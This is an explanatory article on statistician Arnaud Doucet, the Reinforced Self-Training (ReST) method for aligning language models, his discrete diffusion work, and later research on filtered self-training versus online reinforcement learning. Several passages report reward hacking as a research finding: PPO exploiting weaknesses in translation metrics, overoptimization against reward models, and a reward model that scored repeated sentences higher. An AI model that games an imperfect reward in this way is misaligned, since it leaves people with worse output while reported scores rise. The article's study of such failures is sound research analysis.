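# Arnaud Doucet and the use of sampling and self-training to align language models

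## Who is Arnaud Doucet, and what is his connection to AI alignment?

Arnaud Doucet is a statistician and machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He is known for his work on sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of sampling algorithms that extend a set of partial candidates in stages, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Doucet's most direct connection to it is a 2023 paper, written with thirteen co-authors, on Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), a method that fits a language model to human preferences by training it on its own highest-scoring outputs. He is also connected indirectly, because other researchers now use SMC to steer language models as they generate text.

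### From Paris to DeepMind

Doucet received his doctorate from the University of Paris XI, in Orsay, in 1997. An older Oxford profile lists earlier posts at Cambridge, Melbourne, the Institute of Statistical Mathematics in Tokyo and the University of British Columbia, where he held a Canada Research Chair in Stochastic Computation. Throughout, he worked on Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples from a probability distribution to estimate quantities that nobody can calculate exactly.

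Doucet was at Melbourne when he edited *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in Practice* (2001) with Nando de Freitas, then at Berkeley, and Neil Gordon, of Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. De Freitas is also the last author of the later ReST paper. The alumni list on Doucet's *Oxford University Research group* page includes de Freitas, with a Cambridge doctorate of 1999, so their connection predates the book.

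Doucet ran a group at Oxford with George Deligiannidis that began in computational statistics around 2013 and later took up machine learning. Until 2024, he held a statutory professorship (Oxford's name for a chair) alongside a post at DeepMind. He has since worked full-time at DeepMind while holding a visiting professorship at Oxford.

Most of his honours come from statisticians. He gave a Medallion Lecture of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics in 2016 and became a fellow of the institute in 2017. The Royal Statistical Society awarded him the Guy Medal in Silver in 2020 for his work on Bayesian inference and computational statistics (*Announcing our honours recipients for 2020*). A fuller text of the citation, printed by the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, credits him and his co-authors with opening several new sub-areas of the field. In 2024 he received the Akaike Memorial Award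 from the Japanese Statistical Society and was the Breiman Lecturer at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By then his interests had shifted. Doucet writes on his home page that he worked extensively on SMC "in the past", now concentrates on generative modelling, and leads a DeepMind team in generative AI.

### Fitting a language model to human preferences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an output $y$ of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole output:

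$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. In reinforcement learning, $\pi_\theta$ is called a policy. To produce text, a program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process is called sampling, and it can give different outputs for the same input. The policy defines a distribution over an enormous space of texts that is easy to sample from but hard to control, which would be familiar to a Monte Carlo statistician.

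Developers first train a language model, called the policy, to give high probability to text that people have written. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* that probable text is not always text that people prefer, and that some of it is harmful. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge samples of the policy's output, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a number, $R(x, y)$, for an input $x$ and an output $y$. The developers then adjust the policy so that its samples score higher.

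Developers can do this online or offline. In online training, each adjustment changes the policy, so they must repeatedly draw new samples from it and score them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, works this way. The computation required grows with the size of both networks.

Online training can also lead to reward hacking. The reward model only approximates the human judgements it learned from, so a policy continually trained to raise its score can learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. Gulcehre and colleagues noticed this when PPO soon exploited weaknesses in BLEU and BLEURT, two automatic measures of translation quality. Exploiting such weaknesses can raise the score while making the translations worse.

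Offline training uses a fixed set of samples. It takes less compute than online training, and Gulcehre and colleagues regard it as less prone to reward hacking. But the fixed set limits how good the policy can become, and if the set is poorly chosen, the policy may improve little over plain imitation. ReST is meant to avoid this limit while keeping compute low. It alternates between generating a large batch of samples and training offline on the best of them.

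### Doucet's part in ReST

Doucet is the twelfth of the fourteen authors. Symbols beside the names mark eight people as core contributors, three of whom contributed equally as first authors. Neither Doucet nor de Freitas has such a mark. The main text and acknowledgements don't include a list of who did what. Doucet is a statistician, but nothing in the passage that interprets the training step in terms of probability ties it to him. The size and nature of his contribution are therefore unknown.

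Doucet's public posts give no basis for attributing a view on AI risk to him. Between December 2024 and November 2025, he posted and reposted on Bluesky, a social network, about new papers, job openings, summer schools and the state of academia, but not about AI risk, safety or governance. Judging by the title he gave on Bluesky, his Breiman lecture was on diffusion models and optimal transport.

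### Language models that write in parallel

Since ReST, Doucet has worked on discrete diffusion language models. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes from left to right, one token per pass through the network. A discrete diffusion model begins with a block of text in which every token is a blank or a random word, and refines many positions in parallel over several steps. Image generators that turn visual static into a picture use the same principle. Doucet had already published a mathematical framework for discrete diffusion models in 2022 with Andrew Campbell, Joe Benton and others. Campbell is now at DeepMind, and Benton is at Anthropic, another AI company.

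Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data*, studied the variety that uses blanks, or masks. Doucet is the fourth of five authors. Let time run from 0, where the text is intact, to 1, where masks have replaced all of it, and let $\alpha_t$ be the probability that a given token is still visible at time $t$. Generation runs the clock backwards. In a step from $t$ to an earlier time $s$, each mask gives way to a real token with probability

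$$\frac{\alpha_s - \alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}$$

and the network's predictions determine which token it is. After that the token stays put.

The main contribution of the paper is a simpler way to train such a model. The objective in the 2022 framework required one run of the network for every token in the sequence, or else a noisy estimate. Shi and colleagues showed that it reduces to a weighted average of ordinary fill-in-the-blank losses, which needs a single run:

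$$\mathcal{L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\alpha'_t}{1-\alpha_t}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n \text{ masked}} \log \mu^{(n)}_\theta\Big]\, dt$$

where $\mu^{(n)}_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the true token at position $n$, and $\alpha'_t$ is the rate at which $\alpha_t$ changes. If tokens disappear at a constant rate, so that $\alpha_t = 1 - t$, the weight on each loss has size $1/t$, and a wrong guess costs more when few tokens are missing. Two other groups arrived at a similar simplification at about the same time.

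At the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the new objective beat earlier discrete diffusion models on most tests of text prediction but did not match left-to-right models. Shi and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data with near-identical networks and tested them on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense inference. The small left-to-right model reached 30% accuracy after 50,000 training steps, while the small diffusion model needed 200,000. The gap did not widen in larger models. They guess that diffusion models need more training because they have to learn every order of writing instead of only one.

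When a model writes several tokens in one step, it draws each without regard to the others, so the tokens can conflict. If a sentence could end equally well in "New York" or "Los Angeles", two independent draws may produce "New Angeles". Shi and colleagues suspected such conflicts in their image experiments, where they treated pixels as tokens. Revealing fewer tokens in the early steps improved a standard error score for image quality from 70 to 17, with the number of steps unchanged.

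*Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (Campbell, De Bortoli and colleagues, 2025) addresses the conflicts directly. Doucet is the last of its four authors, who include his former doctoral student Campbell and his former postdoctoral researcher Valentin De Bortoli. The first eleven layers of the paper's twelve-layer network draft all the missing tokens independently. The last layer then goes through the draft in a random order and computes how probable each token is given the ones before it in that order. If the draft gave a token probability $p$ and the last layer gives it $q$, the program accepts the token with probability $\min(1, q/p)$. The first time it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and starts a new pass. This rule comes from speculative sampling, an established way to speed up ordinary language models, and is closely related to rejection sampling,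 a standard Monte Carlo method.

On web text, the method matched the quality of standard masked diffusion with about half as many passes through the network. Its samples scored 5.05 at 128 passes on a measure of how improbable they are under GPT-2 (lower is better), while the standard method needed 256 passes to reach that score. The variety of the samples was about the same. Campbell and colleagues also added one checking layer to an existing protein model without retraining the rest, and again needed roughly half as many passes at the upper end of the quality range. Both models had about 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the savings were measured in network passes, not running time.

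This work on masked diffusion aims to train networks to imitate their training data more accurately or with less computation. None of it involves a reward model or human judgements.

*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced a model of the same name on 10 June 2026 that took discrete diffusion to a much larger scale. Google DeepMind made the model by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with about 25 billion parameters, and released the result for anyone to download. It refines blocks of 256 tokens, starting from random words instead of masks, so it can still revise a token it chose a few steps earlier. The DiffusionGemma Team (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, measured about 1,480 tokens per second on a single high-end chip, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 with its own speed-up switched on. However, DiffusionGemma's output is lower in quality. It scored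 69.1% on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, while Gemma 4 scored 88.3%. Gemma 4 also produces more total output when there are more than roughly 32 simultaneous requests.

The contributor list places Doucet and ten others under "Finetuning framework". The group's part of the project is a toolkit that lets outside users adapt the model to their own tasks. The toolkit builds on Hackable Diffusion, a software library that lists Doucet as a sponsor, not an author. Its main demonstration is Sudoku, a natural test for a model that does not write from left to right, because the correct digit for one cell depends on cells that come later. DiffusionGemma solved 0% of the puzzles before adaptation and 84.4% after training on solved examples, and the average number of refinement steps fell from about 41 to 11. The adaptation changed only about 8 million parameters and ran on two chips.

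Some of the gain from zero may come from learning the required format. In the one failed attempt that the DiffusionGemma Team print, the model did not follow the instruction to output only the finished grid. It worked out a wrong grid in its private reasoning and then gave no answer. On a set of biomedical questions, where the unadapted model already did well, the same toolkit raised accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.6%, although the written explanations came much closer to the reference texts.

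Before release, DiffusionGemma went through a separate stage of online reinforcement learning. This raised its reward on tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and reduced the number of refinement steps it needs. The technical report does not connect Doucet with that stage.

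## How does Reinforced Self-Training work, and what did its experiments show?

ReST alternates between a Grow step, which produces and scores samples, and an Improve step, which trains the model on the best of them. Gulcehre and colleagues tried it on machine translation, so here the input $x$ is a sentence in one language and the output $y$ is a translation of it.

### The algorithm

The starting point is a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of sentences paired with human translations. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood

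$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to the human translations. The resulting model is the supervised baseline.

Next, in the Grow step, the model samples many translations of each source sentence and adds them to the human pairs to form a larger pool, $\mathcal{D}_g$. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8, which favours likely tokens slightly more than the model's own probabilities do, because this often gave translations with a broad range of rewards. The reward model then scores the pool, and the program stores the scores.

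The Improve step uses a filter $F(x,y;\tau)$, which equals 1 if the reward $R(x,y)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[F(x,y;\tau)\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ can be any of several losses from offline reinforcement learning. In the basic version it is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so the model learns to imitate the translations that pass the filter. The reward only determines which translations pass, so with a threshold of 0.8, a translation that scores 0.81 counts as much as one that scores 0.99.

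The first threshold is above the pool's average reward. Training continues as long as the reward on held-out sentences improves. Then the threshold rises, the program filters the same pool again, and training resumes from the latest model. Each round leaves fewer translations to train on, and language models quickly overfit small datasets, so the learning rate falls with each Improve step. The last model generates the pool for the next Grow step.

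Suppose the model translates a sentence five times and the translations receive rewards of 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, which average 0.73. A threshold of 0.8 keeps two of them, which average 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.9 keeps only the translation with a reward of 0.95. If the model learned to reproduce the kept translations exactly, its average reward on this sentence would rise from 0.73 to 0.90 and then to 0.95, without any new samples.

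ReST reuses the samples from one Grow step in several Improve steps because sampling takes a lot of compute. Gulcehre and colleagues drew up to 1,000 translations per sentence. Changing the threshold only requires comparing the stored scores with a different number.

The human translations stay in the pool to keep the model from drifting too far from human language. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can degenerate, a failure known as model collapse. But the human translations must pass the filter too, and with 100 samples per sentence, they make up only about one in a hundred pairs in the pool, if it is a plain union of the human and sampled translations, as the paper defines it.

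Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed a similar loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, a user picks one of $K$ samples, favouring those with high reward, and the model retrains on the picks. They proved that a model retrained only on picks converges on the highest-reward outputs and loses its diversity. Mixing in reference data keeps the model close to its starting point, but their bound holds only if the model's own samples make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. ReST is far outside that range, but its experiments used only one or two Grow steps, which leaves little time for diversity to collapse.

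Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on small images, using a classifier's confidence as the reward. When the model trained only on its own selected images, the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. When real images made up two thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

### What the model is fitting

An appendix to the ReST paper describes the method as it would behave with unlimited samples. Let $p(x,y)$ be the distribution of human sentence pairs, $\pi_{\theta_k}(x,y)$ the distribution of pairs whose translations come from the model after $k$ rounds, and $\lambda$ the share of the pool that the model wrote. Filtering at threshold $\tau$ gives the distribution

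$$\pi^{\tau}_{\theta_k}(x,y) \;\propto\; \big\{(1-\lambda)\,p(x,y) + \lambda\,\pi_{\theta_k}(x,y)\big\}\;\mathbb{1}\big[R(x,y) > \tau\big]$$

The Improve step looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from this distribution to the model's own. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Each Improve step therefore removes everything at or below the threshold from the pool's distribution, rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to one, and fits the model to the result. This cutoff is sharp, whereas the reward-tilted distributions used in SMC steering change the probabilities gradually.

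It may seem odd that imitation should count as reinforcement learning. Suppose the aim is to make the model's translations pass the threshold as often as possible, and let $q$ be the distribution that produced the pool. Since $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for every positive number $u$,

$$P_\theta(\text{pass}) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}\,F\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[F\Big(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}\Big)\Big]$$

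On the right-hand side, only $\mathbb{E}_q[F \log \pi_\theta]$ depends on $\theta$, and it is the negative of the ReST loss. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The bound is exact when the model equals $q$ and can loosen as training moves the model away from $q$. A new Grow step draws the pool from the updated model, which makes the bound tight again, apart from the small share of human data.

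In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) make this connection for filtered training in general, where the reward is sparse. They found that reweighting the samples to tighten the bound can improve on plain imitation.

### Is improvement guaranteed?

Gulcehre and colleagues state that if the threshold is at least the model's current average reward, a model trained on the filtered data will have a higher average reward. This is because every sample kept scores above the threshold, so the average of those samples is also above it, and therefore above the model's current average.

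But this is true of the filtered data, and it is true of the model only if the model matches that data. A network of limited size, trained on a finite sample and tested on new sentences, will match it only approximately. Ferbach and colleagues also assume a perfect fit in their proof that reward rises when a model trains only on selected samples.

Filtering can also remove every translation of a hard sentence. If the translations of an easy sentence all score 0.9 and those of a hard one all score 0.5, the average is 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 keeps every translation of the easy sentence and none of the hard one, so training gives the model no direct guidance on the hard sentence. If the model's average reward on the hard sentence then fell to 0.4, the overall average would fall to 0.65, even though the model had matched the remaining data perfectly.

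Gulcehre and colleagues recognised that a single threshold can leave hard sentences without data, so they tried setting a separate threshold for each sentence, for example by keeping only its top-scoring tenth. This generally gave similar results, which suggests that the missing data did little harm to the average reward on their smallest dataset. They also trained for 500,000 updates at each Improve step and kept the version with the best reward score. The claim of guaranteed improvement is therefore better read as a sensible rule for choosing thresholds, supported by checking the reward score.

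### Forerunners

Training a model on its own output is an old idea. In self-training, a model labels new inputs and then learns from both its own labels and the original ones. Junxian He and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, found that this improves translation, especially with noise added to the inputs, but their method had no reward model to pick out the good outputs. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced for the board game Hex, a slow search through possible moves acts as the expert that supplies better examples. A neural network learns to imitate the search and then guides the next one. ReST replaces the search with sampling and a filter. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied a similar loop to reasoning and kept only the chains of reasoning that ended in the correct answer. They also had trouble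 with hard inputs, since a question that the model always gets wrong contributes no training data. They solved this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, having it write reasoning that leads there, and then training it on that reasoning with the hint removed.

The method most similar to ReST is RAFT, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) published four months earlier. RAFT draws $K$ responses to each prompt, trains on the one with the highest reward and repeats. Because it ranks responses within each prompt, it keeps one for every prompt, however hard the prompt is. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST with one Improve step per Grow step and a cutoff at a fixed quantile of the rewards. ReST adds the repeated use of one pool of responses with rising reward thresholds.

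STaR and ReST learn only from good examples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) groups them together for this reason and explains why they are stable. Training that makes bad outputs less likely can continue without limit, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Leaving out the bad outputs avoids this problem, but it also prevents the model from learning from them.

### The translation experiments

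The 2023 experiments used small translation networks that generated at most 128 tokens. The three datasets were IWSLT 2014, a public set of German sentences with English translations; WMT 2020, a much larger public set from Chinese to English; and Web Domain, an internal Google set from English to Chinese. For each source sentence, a Grow step sampled 100 translations on IWSLT, 25 on WMT and 1,000 on Web Domain.

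The reward model was a version of Metric X that scores a translation against the source sentence alone. A version that also uses a human translation tends to give higher scores to anything similar to it, even when the human translation is wrong. The source-only version can score a model's translation above the human one, but bad translations can also get high scores from it more easily.

With one Grow step, each further Improve step raised the average reward on all three datasets. The fullest comparison is on IWSLT, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100:

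| Method | Average reward | Samples drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 70.9 | – |
| Online PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 | 32 million |

(The paper also lists 16 million samples for the supervised baseline, which is odd, since that model trains only on the human pairs.)

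Most of the gain from the first round came from filtering. Training on the whole unfiltered pool added one point, and the four Improve steps, which trained on filtered samples, added another 5.9. The second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT but only 0.8 on Web Domain.

PPO drew 1.5 times as many samples as ReST with one Grow step, but scored 6.2 points lower. PPO's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues thought the drop might be a sign of reward hacking.

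But this comparison probably understates how well PPO can do. PPO trains directly on the reward, so if it gained only 0.7 points, it may not have been well tuned for the task. In the RAFT experiments, which used a 7-billion-parameter model and conversations instead of translations, PPO raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.08, not far behind RAFT's 2.29. The IWSLT result shows only that ReST beat one PPO set-up at a similar scale of sampling.

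Plain imitation also earned higher reward scores than the other losses. On WMT, ReST variants with more elaborate offline losses still beat the supervised baseline, but by less. Q-learning trains a network to predict the eventual reward of each possible next token, and the policy then chooses tokens by those predictions. But the Q-learning models did worse than the supervised baseline, even when they started from it. Gulcehre and colleagues point to earlier evidence that offline Q-learning works poorly when there are many possible actions, and here the model had 32,000 tokens to choose from at every position. The reward also arrives only once the translation is complete, which makes it hard to tell which tokens earned it.

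Unlike ReST, best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to improve output without changing the model itself. The model writes $N$ translations, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The two methods can be combined. The best ReST model needed fewer than 10 samples to match the reward that the supervised baseline reached with 200, so ReST moves much of the computation from each use of the model to its training. With three Improve steps and 200 samples, ReST reached the highest possible reward, above that of the human translations.

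That perfect score deserves suspicion because the same reward model both selected and scored the translations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that too much optimization against a reward model, whether by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, makes the true quality worse.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers an explanation for tasks where each answer is right or wrong. As $N$ grows, the highest-scoring answer comes from whichever group, right or wrong, has more extreme high scores. If the scores of wrong answers vary widely enough, a wrong answer will eventually win. Metric X had a similar weakness with translations, although they are not simply right or wrong. Its scores varied much more among translations that people rated poorly than among those they rated well. Gulcehre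 and colleagues report no human ratings of the best-of-200 translations.

### What people preferred

Human raters compared translations from several ReST models with those from the supervised baseline. They saw a source sentence with one translation from each and scored both from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant beat the baseline by a significant margin. This is the paper's best evidence that the method improves the translations themselves and not only their reward model scores.

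But the ranking of the variants by human ratings did not match their ranking by reward. Raters preferred variants with one Grow step, although a second raised the reward further, so the model with the highest reward in the IWSLT comparison was not the kind they liked most. One variant that did well with raters used BVMPO, a more elaborate loss with a penalty for moving away from the supervised baseline, even though it had scored lower on reward than plain imitation.

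Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the translations it started with. Each Grow step moves it further, which increases the risk of overfitting to the reward model's errors. They had already found one such error while testing the reward model on hand-made examples. Repeating a sentence within a translation sometimes raised its score, regardless of how good the original translation was. They think the reward model scored poor translations unevenly because it had learned mostly from good ones.

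ReST makes such errors easier to catch than online training does, since developers can read the filtered translations before the model trains on them. As a fuller remedy, Gulcehre and colleagues propose retraining the reward model between Grow steps, using human ratings of the latest model's output, but they leave this to future work. It would require a new round of human ratings for every Grow step, which the sample counts and compute savings in their comparison do not include.

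## What did later research make of Reinforced Self-Training?

Four months after ReST, a different group at Google DeepMind applied the idea to mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) called their version ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Neither Doucet nor his ReST co-authors were part of this group, but it thanked Tom Le Paine, a lead author of the ReST paper, for comments on a draft.

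### Self-training as expectation-maximisation

Let $O = 1$ mean that an output is good, and let the probability of this, $p(O=1 \mid x, y)$, grow with the reward. The aim is to make good outputs as likely as possible, which means raising

$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(O=1 \mid x, y)$$

Nobody can add up this sum over all possible texts, so EM works with a lower bound that holds for any distribution $q$ over outputs:

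$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(O=1 \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The E-step holds the model fixed and sets $q$ to the distribution that maximizes the bound, which is the model's own distribution reweighted by $p(O=1 \mid x, y)$. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and trains the model to match it, and neither step can lower the bound.

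In this view, ReST's Grow step supplies the samples for $q$, and each Improve step is an M-step with a stricter definition of "good". ReST-EM uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then keeps the same samples, so there is only one Improve step per batch. With this reward, $q$ is the model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. A model that fitted $q$ exactly would gain nothing from a second round, because all its answers would already be correct. Further rounds can help because a real model only approximates $q$, from a limited number of samples.

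The practical algorithm also departs slightly from the derivation, which gives every problem equal weight. Problems that the model often solves contribute more examples to the training loss. Singh and colleagues limited this imbalance by keeping at most ten correct solutions per problem, out of 32 or 64 samples.

They also changed ReST by leaving human-written solutions out of the pool and by retraining the original model in each round instead of continuing from the latest one. In theory, the starting point should not matter, because the M-step has the same optimum either way. In practice, the two starting points gave similar results on the programming problems in the training domain, but returning to the original model did much better on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

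The experiments used PaLM 2, Google's main language models at the time. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ReST-EM raised test accuracy by 5.9 points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS, a set of programming exercises, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The models learned more from their own correct solutions than from human-written ones, even when Singh and colleagues limited both sets to one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions.

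Extra rounds helped on MATH but not on APPS. The largest model reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test accuracy while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH.

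### Agents, tree search and reflection

*ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2023) adapted ReST to an agent that answers questions by searching the web. In the ReAct format, a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. During the Grow step, the agent works through each of 2,000 questions from start to finish. A language model then ranks several candidates for each step the agent takes, and the agent trains on the top-ranked ones, so the process needs no human labels. Aksitov and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking is closer to RAFT than to ReST's threshold.

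After two rounds, human graders marked 74.4% of the large model's answers correct on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require two facts, up from 68.8%. On 100 new questions held back for testing, the score rose from 68% to 74%. These gains of seven and six questions come from a single run, but automatic grading showed a similar rise on Bamboogle over ten runs. The method helped small models more. The smallest scored 65.9% after training on the large model's second-round data, compared with 44.7% after training on a smaller, hand-filtered set from a pilot.

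A filter that checks only the final answer lets through solutions that are right by luck. Singh and colleagues ran into this when they tried STaR's trick of giving the model the answer as a hint, which produced many more correct answers with faulty reasoning. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, therefore score each step as well. Their program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to explore many continuations of a partial solution. It counts a step as good if some continuation reaches the right answer. The value $v_k$ of a solution after $k$ steps starts at zero, cannot fall below it, and changes at each step by

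$$w_k = \pm\,\frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}$$

with a plus for a good step and a minus for a bad one, where $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed. A correct three-step solution thus rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. A reward model learns to predict these values and guides the next search, while the policy trains on the solutions that reached the right answer.

After two rounds of training with Zhang and colleagues' method, all three models they tested averaged 2.2 to 2.6 points higher across three benchmarks than with ReST-EM. But two of the three scored lower on MATH than before any self-training, even though some of the training questions came from MATH. The comparison may also be unfair to ReST-EM, because their version of it continued training the previous round's model.

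*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second model, the reflector, to self-training. (The first author is Zi-Yi Dou of UCLA, not Doucet.) The reflector reads a failed attempt together with feedback, such as the result of a software test, and writes a correction. If the correction passes, it joins the training data. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, plain self-training raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 8.9% to 37.3%, and adding the reflector raised it to 51.4%. The reflector helped less on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles. The model scored 20.0% at the start, 27.6% with self-training and 29.6% with the reflector. Self-training without the reflector did not close that last gap, even with up to six samples per question. The finished agent runs without the reflector, but training it requires reliable feedback,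 which is not available for many tasks.

Doucet did not co-write any of these papers, which draw on ReST to different degrees. Singh et al. and Aksitov et al. present their methods as modifications of ReST. Zhang et al. build on ReST-EM and cite ReST only in a list of earlier work, and Dou et al. mention ReST as one of several self-training methods.

Many other developers generate, filter and train without reference to ReST, usually calling the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, treat that term as another name for RAFT, credit the method to RAFT and expert iteration, and do not cite ReST. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, sampled solutions from a model partway through reinforcement learning, used the good ones for supervised training, and then returned to reinforcement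 learning. RAFT, STaR and expert iteration all came before ReST, so using the method does not show that developers took it from ReST unless they cite it.

### Filtering and online reinforcement learning

R1's success made its online algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the default choice in many open projects. GRPO samples $n$ responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ the weight

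$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Training makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one of four responses is correct, it gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each, before the division. A filter would give them 1 and 0. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly describes RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, with rewards of 1 or 0.

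Studies of human preferences have favoured online training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap. The gap remained with different kinds of loss and with larger models. ReST is only partly offline, however, because every Grow step draws new samples.

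*Back to Basics* (2024) tests filtering more directly. It compares RAFT with an online version of REINFORCE that measures each response's reward against the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The online method beat RAFT on every dataset and model, and also beat PPO. Even plain REINFORCE had a win rate 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's. These results weaken the evidence for ReST from its translation experiments, which compared it with only one online method, PPO.

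On mathematics, Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They tuned each algorithm separately and measured average accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | LLaMA 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ is an improved version of RAFT. It corrects for samples coming from a slightly older version of the model, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. Like RAFT, it trains only on the best responses.

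The newest comparison, *Is it RL or Data?* (October 2026), found the opposite. It tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a synthetic counting task, with hypotheses fixed before any training. GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 10.9 points on a curated set of prompts and by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets. Three rounds of filtering closed only 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The filtered model scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set, although curation was expected to help it.

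How often the studies drew new samples may explain some of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues drew new responses after every batch of 1,024 prompts, so their version of RAFT is close to online training. The October experiments drew samples for filtering once, or three times in the repeated version, which is much closer to ReST with its one or two Grow steps. But the models and tasks also differed, and the October result comes from a single artificial task. The evidence is stronger for filtering with frequent new samples than for reusing one large pool, as ReST does to save computation.

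### Loss of diversity

Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model trained repeatedly on selected samples of its own output loses diversity. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when one token gets nearly all of it. Entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it, probably because a model with low entropy produces few new lines of reasoning. Allowing each update to raise a token's probability by up to 28%, while still limiting decreases to 20%, kept entropy steadier and improved the later results, so some of the loss of diversity can be avoided without training on failures.

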